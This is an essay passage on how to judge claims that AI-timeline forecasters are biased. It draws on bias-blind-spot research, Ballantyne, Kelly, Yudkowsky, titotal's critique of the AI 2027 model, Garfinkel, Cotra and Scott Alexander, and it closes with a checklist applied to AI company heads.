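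Introspection is a poor way to look for bias because most biases are unconscious. *The Introspection Illusion* (Pronin, 2009) describes a classic experiment in which students watched an interview with a lecturer who had an unfamiliar foreign accent. Some saw a version in which he was warm, and others saw one in which he was cold. Those who saw the warm version found his accent more pleasant, but did not realise that his manner had affected their opinion. Some were confident that the accent had made them like or dislike him.

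The laboratory head may therefore search her mind for a wish to please investors, find only memories of studying data, and conclude that her forecast is unbiased. When she considers the professor, she sees thirty years of papers defending one position. He likewise remembers his own reasoning but sees her fundraising. Telling each other what they were thinking might not help much. In experiments that Ballantyne reviews, observers read or heard other people's accounts of their thoughts and believed the accounts were accurate, but still attributed more bias to those people than to themselves.

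Ballantyne describes two other sources of the blind spot. People tend to assume they see things as they are, so when a well-informed person disagrees with them, they look for a bias to explain the disagreement. In one experiment, American and Canadian students saw self-interest as a bigger influence on the US president's decision to invade Iraq if they opposed the decision than if they supported it. People also like to think well of themselves. In a 1977 study, 94% of college teachers rated their work as above average.

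The blind spot may be correctable. According to Knowt's *The Introspection Illusion*, a set of student study notes, Pronin and Kugler found no blind spot in students who had first read an article about unconscious influences on behaviour.

### Does intelligence protect people?

West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) asked whether able thinkers have a smaller blind spot. As Mandel and colleagues describe the study, participants read about errors such as outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) and rated how prone they and an average person were to each one. People who had higher college entrance scores and who liked careful thought more had larger blind spots. The size of people's blind spots was generally unrelated to how well they did on tasks that measured the biases, so being less biased doesn't seem to explain the larger blind spots.

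The college entrance scores were self-reported, so Mandel and colleagues gave their participants a reasoning test instead. In both of their experiments, people who scored higher had slightly larger blind spots (a correlation of 0.20). In the second, participants also completed tasks designed to produce each of the six biases. The better reasoners were less prone to three of the biases, but this did not account for their larger blind spots. They had larger blind spots in one experiment because they rated themselves as less biased, and in the other because they rated other people as more biased. An AI expert's intelligence is therefore not a reason to believe her when she says she is impartial.

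### Could the experiments be creating the effect?

Mandel and colleagues also tested the introspection explanation and found only limited support for it. Their participants reported relying more on general behaviour than on introspection even when judging themselves, though the difference was larger when they judged others. Differences in how much participants favoured introspection for themselves explained only about 1% of the variation in their blind spots.

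The researchers preferred an explanation based on how people interpret questions. A typical experiment tells participants that psychologists have found some bias in people generally, then asks how biased the average person is. A participant who gives a high rating may only be repeating what she has just read. She hasn't been told that she is biased herself, so she can rate herself more freely. If this is right, most ratings of others should fall above the middle of the scale, and ratings of oneself should vary more. The results matched both predictions. In the first experiment, 74% of participants rated others above the midpoint on average, while 50% rated themselves above it. In the second, the figures were 78% and 62%.

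This is weaker support than it seems. If people rate others as more biased for any reason, more of their ratings of others will tend to fall above the midpoint. Self-ratings should also vary more whatever the explanation, because participants differ from one another but all rate the same average person. And if people only repeat what they are told about others, it is hard to see why the gap disappeared for procrastination and the planning fallacy.

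Comparisons with particular people give mixed results. In their first survey, Pronin and colleagues also asked students about one of their parents, and the students generally rated the parent as no more biased than themselves. In a later experiment, 20 pairs of students who had never met took a fake test of social intelligence. The experimenter told a randomly chosen student in each pair that they had done well and told the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test more valid. These students said that the scores had influenced their partners' opinions of the test more than their own (4.30 against 3.57 on a seven-point scale). But when they were asked about a "self-protective" tendency, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

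People seem to see more bias in a stranger than in themselves, though this evidence comes from only 30 students. To better test the rival explanation, researchers could describe a bias without saying how common it is and check whether the gap shrinks.

### Seeing more self-interest than there is

A gap between the two ratings may mean that people see too little bias in themselves, too much in others, or both. Kruger and Gilovich (1999) found evidence of the second error, which they called naive cynicism. In one of their studies, married people estimated their own share of responsibility for good and bad things in the marriage, then predicted their spouse's answers. They expected their spouses to claim credit and avoid blame, but people tended to claim too much responsibility for the bad things as well as the good. Pronin and colleagues also cite Miller and Ratner (1998), who found that people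 exaggerate how much self-interest shapes other people's decisions.

None of these participants were AI forecasters, and the laboratory head stands to gain far more from her forecast than a spouse does from a questionnaire. But the results are a reason to doubt a critic who finds it obvious that money explains the date she predicts. Money may have some influence on her forecast, but much less than the critic thinks.

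### Four ways to show that an opponent is biased

If impressions of bias are unreliable, a critic needs a better reason to think an opponent is biased. Ballantyne compares four strategies for finding one. Suppose the laboratory head and the professor have read the same papers and respect each other's ability, but she predicts 2028 and he predicts 2070.

The laboratory head starts from her belief that AGI will arrive by 2028 and concludes that the professor is wrong. She thinks he knows the research, is clever and has not made a careless slip, so she infers that he must be biased. Ballantyne calls this dogmatic dismissal and rejects it because it would let her dismiss anybody who disagreed with her, including people she knows to be better forecasters. The professor could use the same reasoning against her, and it also violates Christensen's independence requirement.

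One way to argue that an opponent is biased is to start from evidence that he ignores. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gives the example of members of the Flat Earth Society who have seen photographs of the earth from space. They have evidence that allows only one reasonable conclusion, so something else must explain their belief. This strategy can work on questions about what AI has already done. If the professor had studied the mathematics results of July 2025 and still insisted that no AI could reach gold-medal standard, the laboratory head could fairly suspect a bias. The strategy seldom works on dates, because the two can accept the same published results and agree that problems remain, while he thinks those problems will take 44 years and she thinks they will take two. She would also have to check that he means the same thing by AGI as she does.

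One strategy is to **start from a known biasing factor**, which is how the listener at the music contest discounted the opinion of Aksel's father. To use it against the laboratory head, a critic would need good reason to think that raising money tends to distort founders' forecasts, that this applies to her forecast, and that nothing he knows of counteracts it. Ballantyne finds this strategy more promising but thinks critics are often too sure of the premises. Their theories about what biases people are rough. For example, forecasters wrongly expected AI companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores.

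Observers also tend to explain behaviour by a person's character and overlook the situation. When a cyclist crashes, they tend to think he is reckless, though he may be a careful rider who was late for an appointment. A critic who hears the laboratory head say "2028" on stage may attribute her answer to greed, when the interviewer had asked her for the earliest plausible date. If the critic runs a rival company and is raising money too, accusing her of greed discredits his own forecast as much as hers.

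**Starting from one's own neutrality.** Someone in a disagreement might reason that one side must be biased and that, since they are not, the other person must be. The philosopher Richard Fumerton defends something like this argument. He thinks he knows himself better than many other academics do, and that this gives him a more neutral perspective on philosophy and politics, though he admits that he risks "sounding like a bit of a jerk". In the AI dispute, a blogger with no shares and no employer in the industry might argue this way against the laboratory head. But his readers may come to him for scepticism, which could bias him, and the blind spot makes his feeling of neutrality poor evidence that he is neutral. He also has to show that bias explains the disagreement better than a difference in evidence does, which is difficult if she has tested models he has never seen.

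Ballantyne compares people who rely on this feeling to the pilot who may be short of oxygen. In the early twentieth century, the physiologist J. S. Haldane tested the effects of thin air in a steel chamber. During one test, onlookers saw that two scientists inside were blue and could hardly stand, so they let air back in. One of the scientists indignantly wrote that "some bastard has turned tap". Haldane later said he had always felt quite sane during such experiments.

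### Looking for what would correct the bias

Ballantyne uses the term "enlightening factor" for anything that counteracts a bias, such as the special training that Aksel's father might have had. A critic who has never looked for such a factor can truthfully say that he knows of none. Ballantyne therefore also requires anyone making the argument from a biasing factor to have searched properly for enlightening factors. Ballantyne doubts that people usually do this, because those who expect their opponents to be biased look for signs of bias instead.

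A critic could find out whether the laboratory head pays someone to argue against her dates, or whether she would lose a lot of money by buying computing power for an AGI that came late. The critic could also ask whether the professor regularly tests new models or has publicly changed his mind before. The AI Futures Project's published grades for its own scenario may also counteract bias, since they make its errors easier to see and could discourage exaggeration, although the group does the grading. Such factors don't prove that a forecast is sound, but a critic who leaves them out gives an incomplete account of the forecaster's situation.

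Ballantyne accepts that some accusations of bias are justified, and thinks people may discount the opinions of Aksel's father and of climate researchers paid by the oil industry. He concludes that in harder disputes people often lack good enough reasons to debunk their opponents, so they should do it less. They should also hold disputed views with less confidence, because an opposing opinion they cannot discount still counts against their own.

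Ballantyne published this argument in 2015, before Mandel and colleagues questioned what the blind spot experiments measure. If the experiments' questions partly create the effect, his case against trusting one's own neutrality is somewhat weaker. But even if nobody had a blind spot, a critic would still need evidence that the factor biases people and that nothing corrects it.

### Kelly: judging bias from where one stands

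Ballantyne and Christensen want people to judge an opponent's bias without relying on their own view of the question. In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), Thomas Kelly argues that this is often impossible. He says bias is typically a systematic departure from a standard, such as accuracy. To tell that a bathroom scale reads too heavy, for example, one needs some idea of what things weigh. People who disagree about the facts will therefore disagree about who is biased.

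Suppose a researcher expects AGI around 2030, and the professor's whole department has said 2070 for years. Each side will see the other's forecasts as skewed, hers toward early dates and theirs toward late ones. On Kelly's view, she may be rationally committed to thinking them biased even if she knows nothing about how they reached their date. This helps explain why people accused of bias so often accuse the other side of it in return. It also suggests that even people who reasoned well would have some of the blind spot. Ballantyne notes an argument, going back to Kant, that nobody can regard a belief as biased while still holding it.

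Kelly's account explains why the researcher thinks the department is biased, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to agree with her. A listener who is undecided about AGI, and already knows she expects it around 2030, learns nothing new from her accusation. She inferred the accusation from her date, so she can't use it to support that date. To persuade him, she has to show him the evidence for 2030, or evidence of the department's bias that he can accept without first agreeing with her about AGI.

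### Knowledge of biases as ammunition

Learning about biases can make people worse at judging arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, gave an example in his 2007 essay *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*. He told his mother that when experts say they are 99% sure, they are right only about 70% of the time. He hastily added that she should apply this to everyone, including herself, and not just to people she disagreed with. She replied that this was great and she would use it all the time.

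Yudkowsky also cites experiments in which people who knew more about politics were more prone to some biases, because they could find more to say against arguments they disliked. His warning applies equally to people who share his fears about AI and people who don't. Critics have accused AI forecasters of so many biases that an informed reader can find one to cite against any forecast.

A reader who looks for bias only in forecasts she disagrees with can go wrong even if each of her criticisms is fair. Suppose that five equally good forecasters say 2030, five say 2060, and all ten have some motive that would justify halving the weight of their opinions. If she halves the weight of all ten, the average stays at 2045. If she looks for motives only when a date seems too early to her, she halves the weight of the 2030 forecasts alone and gets an average of 2050. The average has then moved five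 years towards her existing view, though she has learned nothing about AI.

Yudkowsky warns that even the idea of a clever person arguing in bad faith is dangerous, because people can use it to dismiss anyone intelligent who tells them something unwelcome. People can misuse the idea of a bias blind spot in the same way. If the laboratory head says she doesn't feel biased, a critic who has read about the blind spot can dismiss this by replying that biased people never feel biased.

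### When a denial counts as a confession

Some evidence supports the critic's reply to the laboratory head. Pronin and colleagues asked 91 Stanford students to compare themselves with other students there on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The researchers then explained that most people overrate themselves in this way, and asked the students how objective measures would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 said they had rated themselves too highly, while the other 60 said their ratings were accurate or too modest.

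But some of those 60 were probably right. If the 91 were typical Stanford students and "average" meant the middle student, up to 45 of them were better than average. In that case, at least 15 of the 60 were wrong, but nobody could have identified them from their denials, because the students who were right gave the same answers.

A critic can count a denial of bias as evidence of bias only if he has reason to think that biased people deny being biased more often than unbiased people do. Suppose he gives the laboratory head a 50% chance of being biased. If 90% of biased forecasters and 99% of unbiased ones would deny it, her denial should lower his estimate slightly, to 48%. If instead only 60% of unbiased forecasters would deny it, because they are more willing to admit that they might be biased, her denial should raise his estimate to 60%, but an admission should lower it to 20%.

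A critic who asks her whether she is biased can't reasonably count both a denial and an admission against her. His estimate of how likely she is to be biased, before he asks, must equal the average of his estimates after each possible answer, weighted by how likely he thinks each answer is. If one answer would raise his estimate, the other must lower it. A critic who says that her denial proves her company's culture has biased her, and that an admission would have proved it too, hasn't learned anything by asking. The same goes for someone who tells the professor that only a man in denial about AI would deny being in denial.

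## When is it better to examine the forecast's evidence?

A critic learns little by asking the laboratory head whether she is biased, but he could ask to see her calculation. If he can follow all of it, he may no longer need to know anything about her. *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) explains why with an example. A famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each tell a listener, Arthur, something surprising about rocks without giving a reason, and Arthur sensibly believes the geologist and doubts the boy. Both then make full and equally good technical cases, and Arthur checks the references and finds them accurate. As long as he knows enough to understand the cases, the geologist's fame should now count for very little.

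Knowing who the speakers are doesn't make their arguments unimportant in the same way. Suppose one person gives Arthur a detailed explanation of a claim in physics, while another supports a different claim with an argument that has several unsupported steps and says this is the best case he can make. If Arthur learns that both are physicists, or that both are clowns, he should still find the first claim much more plausible.

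### Why the author stops mattering

Yudkowsky compares this to a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. While it runs, there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery, so someone who knows only that it is night should say 9%. Someone who can see the sprinkler running should say 90%, and should still say 90% after looking at the clock. The time affects the pavement only through the sprinkler, so anyone who knows whether the sprinkler is running can ignore the time. This is called screening off.

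Similarly, a true claim tends to have evidence in its favour, and the evidence persuades experts. An expert's belief is a sign that good evidence exists, but a reader who already has the evidence doesn't need the sign. If P(truth | argument) is the probability that a claim is true given the argument for it, the principle is:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The laboratory head's need for money is irrelevant for the same reason if it affects only what she says, but it may also affect which evidence she shows. Suppose a chart of AI performance has a 50% chance of looking steep if AGI is coming before 2030 and a 20% chance if it isn't. If a chart picked at random looks steep, a reader who gave AGI before 2030 a 20% chance should raise that to 38%. If the laboratory head instead searched ten independent charts for a steep one, she would very probably have found one whether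 or not AGI is coming before 2030 (99.9% against 89%), so the reader should raise it only to 22%, even though the chart is just as accurate. The reader would need to see all ten charts to be able to ignore her need for investors' money.

### When readers can't see the whole argument

Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can ignore authority completely. A leading expert is less likely to have overlooked counterevidence, and judging whether a step in an argument is sound may take intuitions that come only from decades of work. He thinks people should trust a statement slightly more if it comes from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote about probability, than if it comes from Yudkowsky himself. But when Yudkowsky found a minor mistake in one of Jaynes's books, the algebra counted for more than Jaynes's fifty extra years of experience.

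In a comment on the essay, Robin Hanson wrote that people rarely publish full technical cases for readers able to follow them, and that the arguments they do publish are often a small fraction of what convinced them. A commenter in 2024 worried about readers who overrate themselves, since popular cranks are often better than experts at explaining and debating, and their audiences wrongly believe they know enough to judge. A single flaw can ruin an argument, and a partial check may miss it. Yudkowsky wrote in a comment that his advice doesn't apply to global warming, because there are so many relevant observations that someone who tries to check them alone will do even worse than someone who tries to work out whom to trust.

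### A physicist checks the AI 2027 model

*AI 2027* came with a mathematical model of when a company would develop a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. He had planned to ignore the scenario and wait for its predictions to fail, but it kept spreading, so he read the code.

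The simpler version of the model extends METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete with 80% success, starting from 15 minutes in 2025. The forecasters estimated how long a task a superhuman coder would have to manage. Eli Lifland chose ten years of human work, and Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. They gave roughly a 45% chance to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, and so on. titotal pointed out that these times add up to a fixed total:

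4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The first ten doublings of task length take 29 months, the next ten take about 10, and all later doublings combined take less than six. The task length therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, regardless of the starting length or the length a superhuman coder needs. If AI could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work today, the curve would reach 15 minutes in 44 months and pass every longer task length within the next month. A Reddit user tried this starting point in the forecasters' simulation, which also includes slower curves, and the median date for a superhuman coder was still as early as 2035.

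The forecasters also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. When titotal ran this part of the model backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was 3–30%.

The more complex version of the model was supposed to start from scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning problems. A curve the forecasters had fitted to these scores implied that AI would match the best human between early 2026 and early 2027. But titotal found that the simulation instead used ranges the forecasters had chosen themselves, which ran from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic and from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland. titotal at first called the write-up's account of this a falsehood, then apologised when he found that one of its tables listed the chosen ranges. He still thought the write-up was misleading.

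His broadest objection was that the data could support almost any date. METR had published only 11 data points, and he fitted two three-parameter curves to them about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached infinity, while the other reached only tasks that take a few months. He drew six curves by finding plausible reasons to ignore some points or expect the trend to change, and their predictions for the arrival of a superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never.

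### The forecasters' reply

The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025), in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, attribute the poor results from running the model backwards largely to a bug in the code. Fixing it made the median date about nine months later. They also made changes suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of their own. Together, the changes moved Lifland's median in the simpler version from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

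They kept the curve that reaches infinity, and now think they should have given it more than 45%. METR measures a task by how long it takes a person, so an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have no limit on this scale. If AI can reach that level after a finite amount of progress, the doublings must come faster at some point. This is a fair argument for some curve that bends upwards, but it doesn't show that each doubling should take 10% less time than the one before, or when the bend should begin. Lifland had already called the choice of curve fairly arbitrary.

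Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, had meanwhile gone through titotal's objections one by one.

| titotal's objection | Lifland and Kokotajlo | Mowshowitz |
|---|---|---|
| One curve reaches infinity in 45 months from any starting point | The curve deserves more weight than they gave it | The nanosecond test exposes a flaw, but it doesn't matter when the model starts at 15 minutes |
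| Run backwards, the model contradicts Jurkovic's estimate | Largely a bug, which they fixed | Technically correct, and a reason to expect smaller speed-ups |
| The simulation doesn't use the RE-Bench curve | They combined the parts of the model badly | The forecasters should have explained it, but a calculation can inform a judgment without going into the simulation |
| Many different curves fit the data | They agree | He agrees, and thinks forecasters are more certain than they should be |

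Mowshowitz concluded that the objections changed the likely dates but not the basic picture of AI speeding up its own development. He also guessed that progress would be slower than the forecasters expected.

### What each kind of argument found

Nobody could have found the nine-month bug by studying Lifland's motives. A critic who accused him of wanting early dates might have guessed the direction of the error but not its size, and the accusation would not have given Lifland anything specific to fix.

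But some relevant facts were not in the equations. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the group wrote the scenario because they didn't think there were good scenarios that tried to play events out from start to finish. One of the forecasters had earlier explained that they first set it in 2027 because of his central estimate, which he based on general arguments and a very crude version of the later model.

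The published model was therefore partly a check on an opinion that the forecasters already held. A reader who shifted her own forecast towards 2027 because of the curve should shift it back if the curve fails, but she has less reason to if she shifted it because she trusted the forecasters' general judgment. Wherever the date depends on inputs that the forecasters chose by judgment, readers are still relying on that judgment. Yudkowsky's principle doesn't apply to those inputs unless readers can also see and assess the reasons for choosing them.

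Mowshowitz praised the critique but also wrote about its author. He objected that titotal had called the model "bad" in his title and had dismissed the forecast before looking at it. He listed recent headlines from titotal's blog, many of them sceptical about AI or the people who expect the most from it, but added that he wasn't accusing titotal of having an axe to grind. None of this is evidence about whether the code had a bug, as Mowshowitz made clear by discussing the technical points separately.

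The headlines could still help a reader who sees only titotal's list of errors, because a habitual sceptic may look harder for errors that make a date too early than for ones that make it too late. When the forecasters fixed the bug, the curve that reaches infinity fitted METR's past data much better, and the ordinary exponential curve fitted worse. They admitted that this was luck, since they hadn't tested the fit before publishing. But they wanted their model to survive the criticism, so a reader should also be careful about relying on them to say what titotal missed.

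Mowshowitz also complained that titotal, as a physicist, was holding AI forecasts to the standards of physics. Checking the code can't settle this complaint, because it is about how good a model must be before anyone acts on it. titotal wanted strong theory or a good fit with past data, and advised people to make plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that people can't avoid decisions that depend on AGI's arrival. Someone considering law school has to pay now for a career that AGI might cut short, and ignoring that possibility amounts to assuming that AGI is far away. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models* calls the technical critique phenomenal, but finds titotal much more confident in his philosophical conclusions than in his technical ones.

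titotal gave good reasons to think that the model couldn't support so early a date, but he didn't show that a superhuman coder would come later. In the terms used earlier, he undercut the forecast without rebutting it. By August 2026 the forecasters judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, but a forecast can turn out nearly right even if the model behind it was poor.

### Judging a forecaster by past predictions

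Sometimes a forecaster gives readers almost no argument to examine. In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post, usually called "Death with Dignity", saying that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone soon. The researcher Ben Garfinkel noticed that the post caused a big reaction even though it contained no substantial new arguments, and concluded that people were deferring to Yudkowsky himself. He therefore examined some of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022).

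In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for an AI that would improve itself far beyond human level. About two years later, he guessed that his own team's AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Garfinkel also argued that Yudkowsky had later been too sure that AI would advance in a sudden leap, within a single project and without much computing power, and that he had treated early arguments about the danger from AI as nearly decisive when they still had important gaps.

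Critics objected that Yudkowsky was barely out of his teens when he made the earliest predictions, and that he tells visitors to his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as another person's work. In later reflections on the essay, Garfinkel replied that few people of that age decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organisation and spend years trying to prevent it. He also thought the nanotechnology prediction was strikingly similar to the one Yudkowsky was making about AI in 2022.

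These predictions are hard to score without stated probabilities. Yudkowsky called his 2005–2020 range "only a guess". A miss would be more surprising if he gave that range a 90% chance of being right than if he gave it 70%, because the chance of a miss would be 10% rather than 30%. His prediction that AI will advance in a sudden leap is still disputed, and some of Garfinkel's critics agreed with it. Someone who counts it as a mistake because they expect gradual progress is using their own view of AI to judge Yudkowsky's reliability, which Christensen's independence requirement forbids.

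Garfinkel had called his examples "cherry-picked", and a LessWrong commenter asked why he hadn't chosen them more fairly. Garfinkel later explained that he had formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record while reading old papers and mailing lists, then used the examples that came to mind. He thought he might have included more favourable ones if he had reflected longer. He said that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly. A list of mistakes can't show how often someone is wrong, because four mistakes would be a terrible record in five predictions but might be an excellent one in fifty.

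The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a different objection. He thought that breaking new ground inevitably led to a mixed record, and that most people with cleaner records had never made a big claim. He thought Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but he believed people should use deference mainly to decide which ideas to take seriously, not which probabilities to adopt. On that basis, he would defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone's.

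Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but pointed out that people in his community already took the danger from AI seriously and now needed to know whether the risk was closer to 5% or 99%. He also argued that a pioneer may be attached to his theory, and may have arrived at it early because he was too confident. Garfinkel is right that originality doesn't make someone's probabilities accurate, but a handful of selected predictions isn't enough to tell how far to correct them.

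A track record is meta-level evidence, because it concerns the forecaster rather than AI, but it isn't a claim about motive. When Garfinkel said that Yudkowsky's record suggested "a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions", he was describing a pattern of errors. He didn't need to know whether fear, ambition or inexperience had led Yudkowsky to expect a nanotechnology war. Proving that Yudkowsky had a motive to exaggerate would not have shown that his predictions were usually wrong.

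### A forecast based on brains

Critics of one well-known forecast examined both its reasoning and the track record of its method. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, drafted a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used comparisons with biology, which she called biological anchors, to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system. Her lowest anchor was the computation that a human brain performs while a child grows up, and her highest was all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution. She gave each anchor a weight, then projected how quickly computing would get cheaper, how quickly algorithms would improve and how much companies would spend. Her central estimate was about 2050.

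Yudkowsky replied in December 2021 that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that comparing them is little help in predicting when AI will arrive. He also pointed out that similar forecasts had failed before. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and expected human-level machines by about 2010. A reader who can't assess the comparison with brains can still take Moravec's failed forecast into account, though one failure is weak evidence against a whole method.

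Yudkowsky gave no date of his own. He called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", but admitted that his behaviour seemed to imply a central estimate well before 2050.

People have recently argued about whether Yudkowsky or Cotra was closer to right. If AI arrives as soon as many forecasters now expect, Yudkowsky will have been closer on the date, and by 2022 Cotra had moved her central estimate to about 2040. But Yudkowsky's "well before 2050" would fit 2025 or 2040 equally well, so it is much easier to get right than a set of probabilities for particular years.

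Because Cotra published her inputs, other people can look for the error. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Epoch AI later estimated that, for language models, they had halved it about every eight months. Over five years, halving every two and a half years cuts the computation needed by a factor of 4, while halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 180. If the faster rate also applies to transformative AI, this one input would have made her date much too late, even if her comparison with brains was sound. But the faster rate doesn't show that the comparison was sound, so Yudkowsky's main objection remains open.

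The date isn't settled either. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still gave 2050 as their median date for AGI, assuming it comes this century. The AI Futures Project expected AI to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. Neither group was forecasting exactly the same thing as Cotra. Anyone who says today who was right is relying on one of these newer forecasts, which are also uncertain.

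### Motives, track record and direct examination compared

| What the reader examines | What it can show | What it leaves open | Cost | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motives | The forecaster might have said the same thing whatever the evidence | Whether the forecast is wrong, and usually by how much | Little to allege, but a lot to measure the effect | Readers who have to take the forecaster's word |
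| Track record | How often similar forecasts missed, and in which direction | Why they missed, and whether the new question is similar enough | Finding and scoring all the old predictions, including the correct ones | Readers without technical skills, if enough predictions have been settled |
| Direct examination | Which step fails, and how much correcting it changes the date | Evidence that the forecaster left out, and inputs chosen by judgment | Often weeks of skilled work, though a single step may take an hour | Readers with the skill to follow the argument and access to the data |

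Examining the evidence directly is usually best for someone who can do it, because it produces a correction that other people can check. But titotal's critique was almost as long as the document it criticised, and it covered only one part of *AI 2027*. Most readers will never do this much work on a single forecast. Garfinkel says that if he had ten hours to form a view on some use of nanotechnology, he would want to know what people who had studied the question believed, rather than try to learn the chemistry and engineering himself. For a reader in that position, the forecasters' records and motives matter a good deal, as in the earlier model of testimony.

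A reader can also rely on other people's examinations, especially where opponents agree. Someone who can't read code has good reason to believe that a bug in the *AI 2027* model shifted its forecast by about nine months. titotal found it while looking for faults, and Lifland and Kokotajlo, who would have preferred a smaller correction, worked out its size. She has much less reason to accept either side's view of the curve that reaches infinity, because they still disagree about it. If the curve matters to her decision, she could spend an hour checking the sum that comes to 45 months, which needs only school mathematics, and skip the other equations.

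## How can a bias argument be checked before it is used?

Readers who don't have time to examine a forecast still have to decide how much weight to give a claim that the forecaster is biased. In the Slate Star Codex essay *Caution On Bias Arguments*, Scott Alexander makes four complaints about dismissing an opinion as the product of bias, then describes when he thinks a bias argument is fair.

### Alexander's complaints

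The moon colonies example illustrates his complaint that everybody has biases in several directions, and so does his own background. A critic could suspect him of conservatism because he is a well-off straight white man, or of liberalism because he is a college-educated Jewish atheist in the San Francisco Bay Area.

People also notice the biases that hurt their own side and overlook the ones that help it. In one experiment, researchers showed supporters of Israel and supporters of Palestine a video about the two that was meant to be neutral. Each group thought it favoured the other side.

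People with a stake in a question can be more knowledgeable about it as well as more biased. An immigrant has more to lose from immigration rules than a citizen does, but probably also knows more about them. Alexander's hardest example is a debate between King Edward and a Jew about whether to expel the Jews from England. The Jew has far more at stake, but it would be wrong to discount his argument for that reason. Alexander has no principle for deciding when to trust the more affected person less and when to trust them more, and he expects people to pick whichever answer suits their side.

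Some of his examples are partly about what people ought to do, and in those cases the wishes of the people affected matter in themselves. One reader commented that the danger of cigarettes is different, because it is a question of fact and the answer doesn't depend on whom it would harm. The arrival of AGI is also a question of fact, so the laboratory head's stake gives her no special claim to be believed. But her job lets her test unreleased models, so a critic who discounts her forecast because she needs money should still give weight to what she has seen.

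Alexander's last complaint is that a person accused of bias can't do anything with the accusation. If someone asks whether he holds an opinion only because of where he grew up, he can examine the opinion and find that it still seems right. He then doesn't know whether to drop it, keep it and feel guilty, or accuse the other person in return. Another reader suggested that critics should name a fact the person may have missed and say where to find it. For example, a critic could send the professor a set of test results instead of calling him biased.

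### Are his conditions too strict?

Alexander accepts a bias argument if it gives people surprising information, such as that a drug's maker ran the study supporting it. He also accepts one if the critic can measure the bias or point to a less biased source, such as laboratories with no ties to drug companies. Friends who trust each other can usefully raise possible biases in private. Above all, he thinks people should examine their own biases. He suspects he is biased against communism because many communists he met were nasty to him, so he reads communist books and looks for good communist arguments.

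The conditions about surprise, measurement and alternatives would exclude some good arguments if applied as strict rules. What counts as surprising depends on the audience. The laboratory head knows that she is raising money, but her listeners may not. Alexander also assumes that people with any self-awareness have already allowed for their own biases, but the experiments on the bias blind spot give reason to doubt this.

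If a bias had to be measured before anyone could act on it, the listener at the music contest couldn't discount what Aksel's father says, since nobody there has measured how much fathers overrate their sons. Alexander's own example of a measured bias doesn't fully meet that requirement either. If 90% of social scientists are registered Democrats, we know which party they prefer but not how much that preference affects their findings. A reader who can't find a less biased source can still give every available forecaster less weight and be less certain of any date.

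His conditions are therefore better as reasons to take a bias argument more seriously than as requirements for making one.

### A sequence of checks

A critic who wants to use a bias argument against an AI forecast could go through these steps:

1. Name the mechanism: who gains from which statement, and how.
2. Before looking at the record, write down which way the motive should push the forecast and by roughly how much.
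3. Find evidence of bias that doesn't assume the disputed forecast is wrong.
4. Compare the forecaster with people who know about as much but lack the motive.
5. Look for statements that the motive would discourage.
6. Look for anything that would correct the bias.
7. Apply the same test to oneself and one's allies.
8. Change the forecast by a stated amount, or leave it alone.

The example in the rest of this section is the common accusation that the heads of AI companies predict AGI too early because they need investment.

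### What the accusation predicts

The supposed mechanism is that early dates attract investors, so a company head who needs their money either misjudges the date or misreports it.

Anthropic's finances partly fit this. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reviews the document the company had to publish before selling shares to the public, and quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025 and had $4.6 billion in revenue. It therefore needed outside money when Amodei made his best-known forecasts that March. But by the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and Mowshowitz considers it profitable.

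But according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Anthropic has also promised since late 2025 to buy at least $417 billion of computing, or nearly 13 years of revenue at the rate of early 2026. So the company may still depend on investors, even though it doesn't need them to pay this year's bills.

The direction of the bias seems clear, although a company head might also avoid very early dates for fear of looking foolish if they prove wrong. The critic has to guess the size of the bias. He might predict in writing that company heads who are raising money will give dates at least two years earlier than equally well-informed people who aren't raising money. He might also predict that these company heads will give investors earlier dates than they give everyone else, and that their dates will move later once they have the money.

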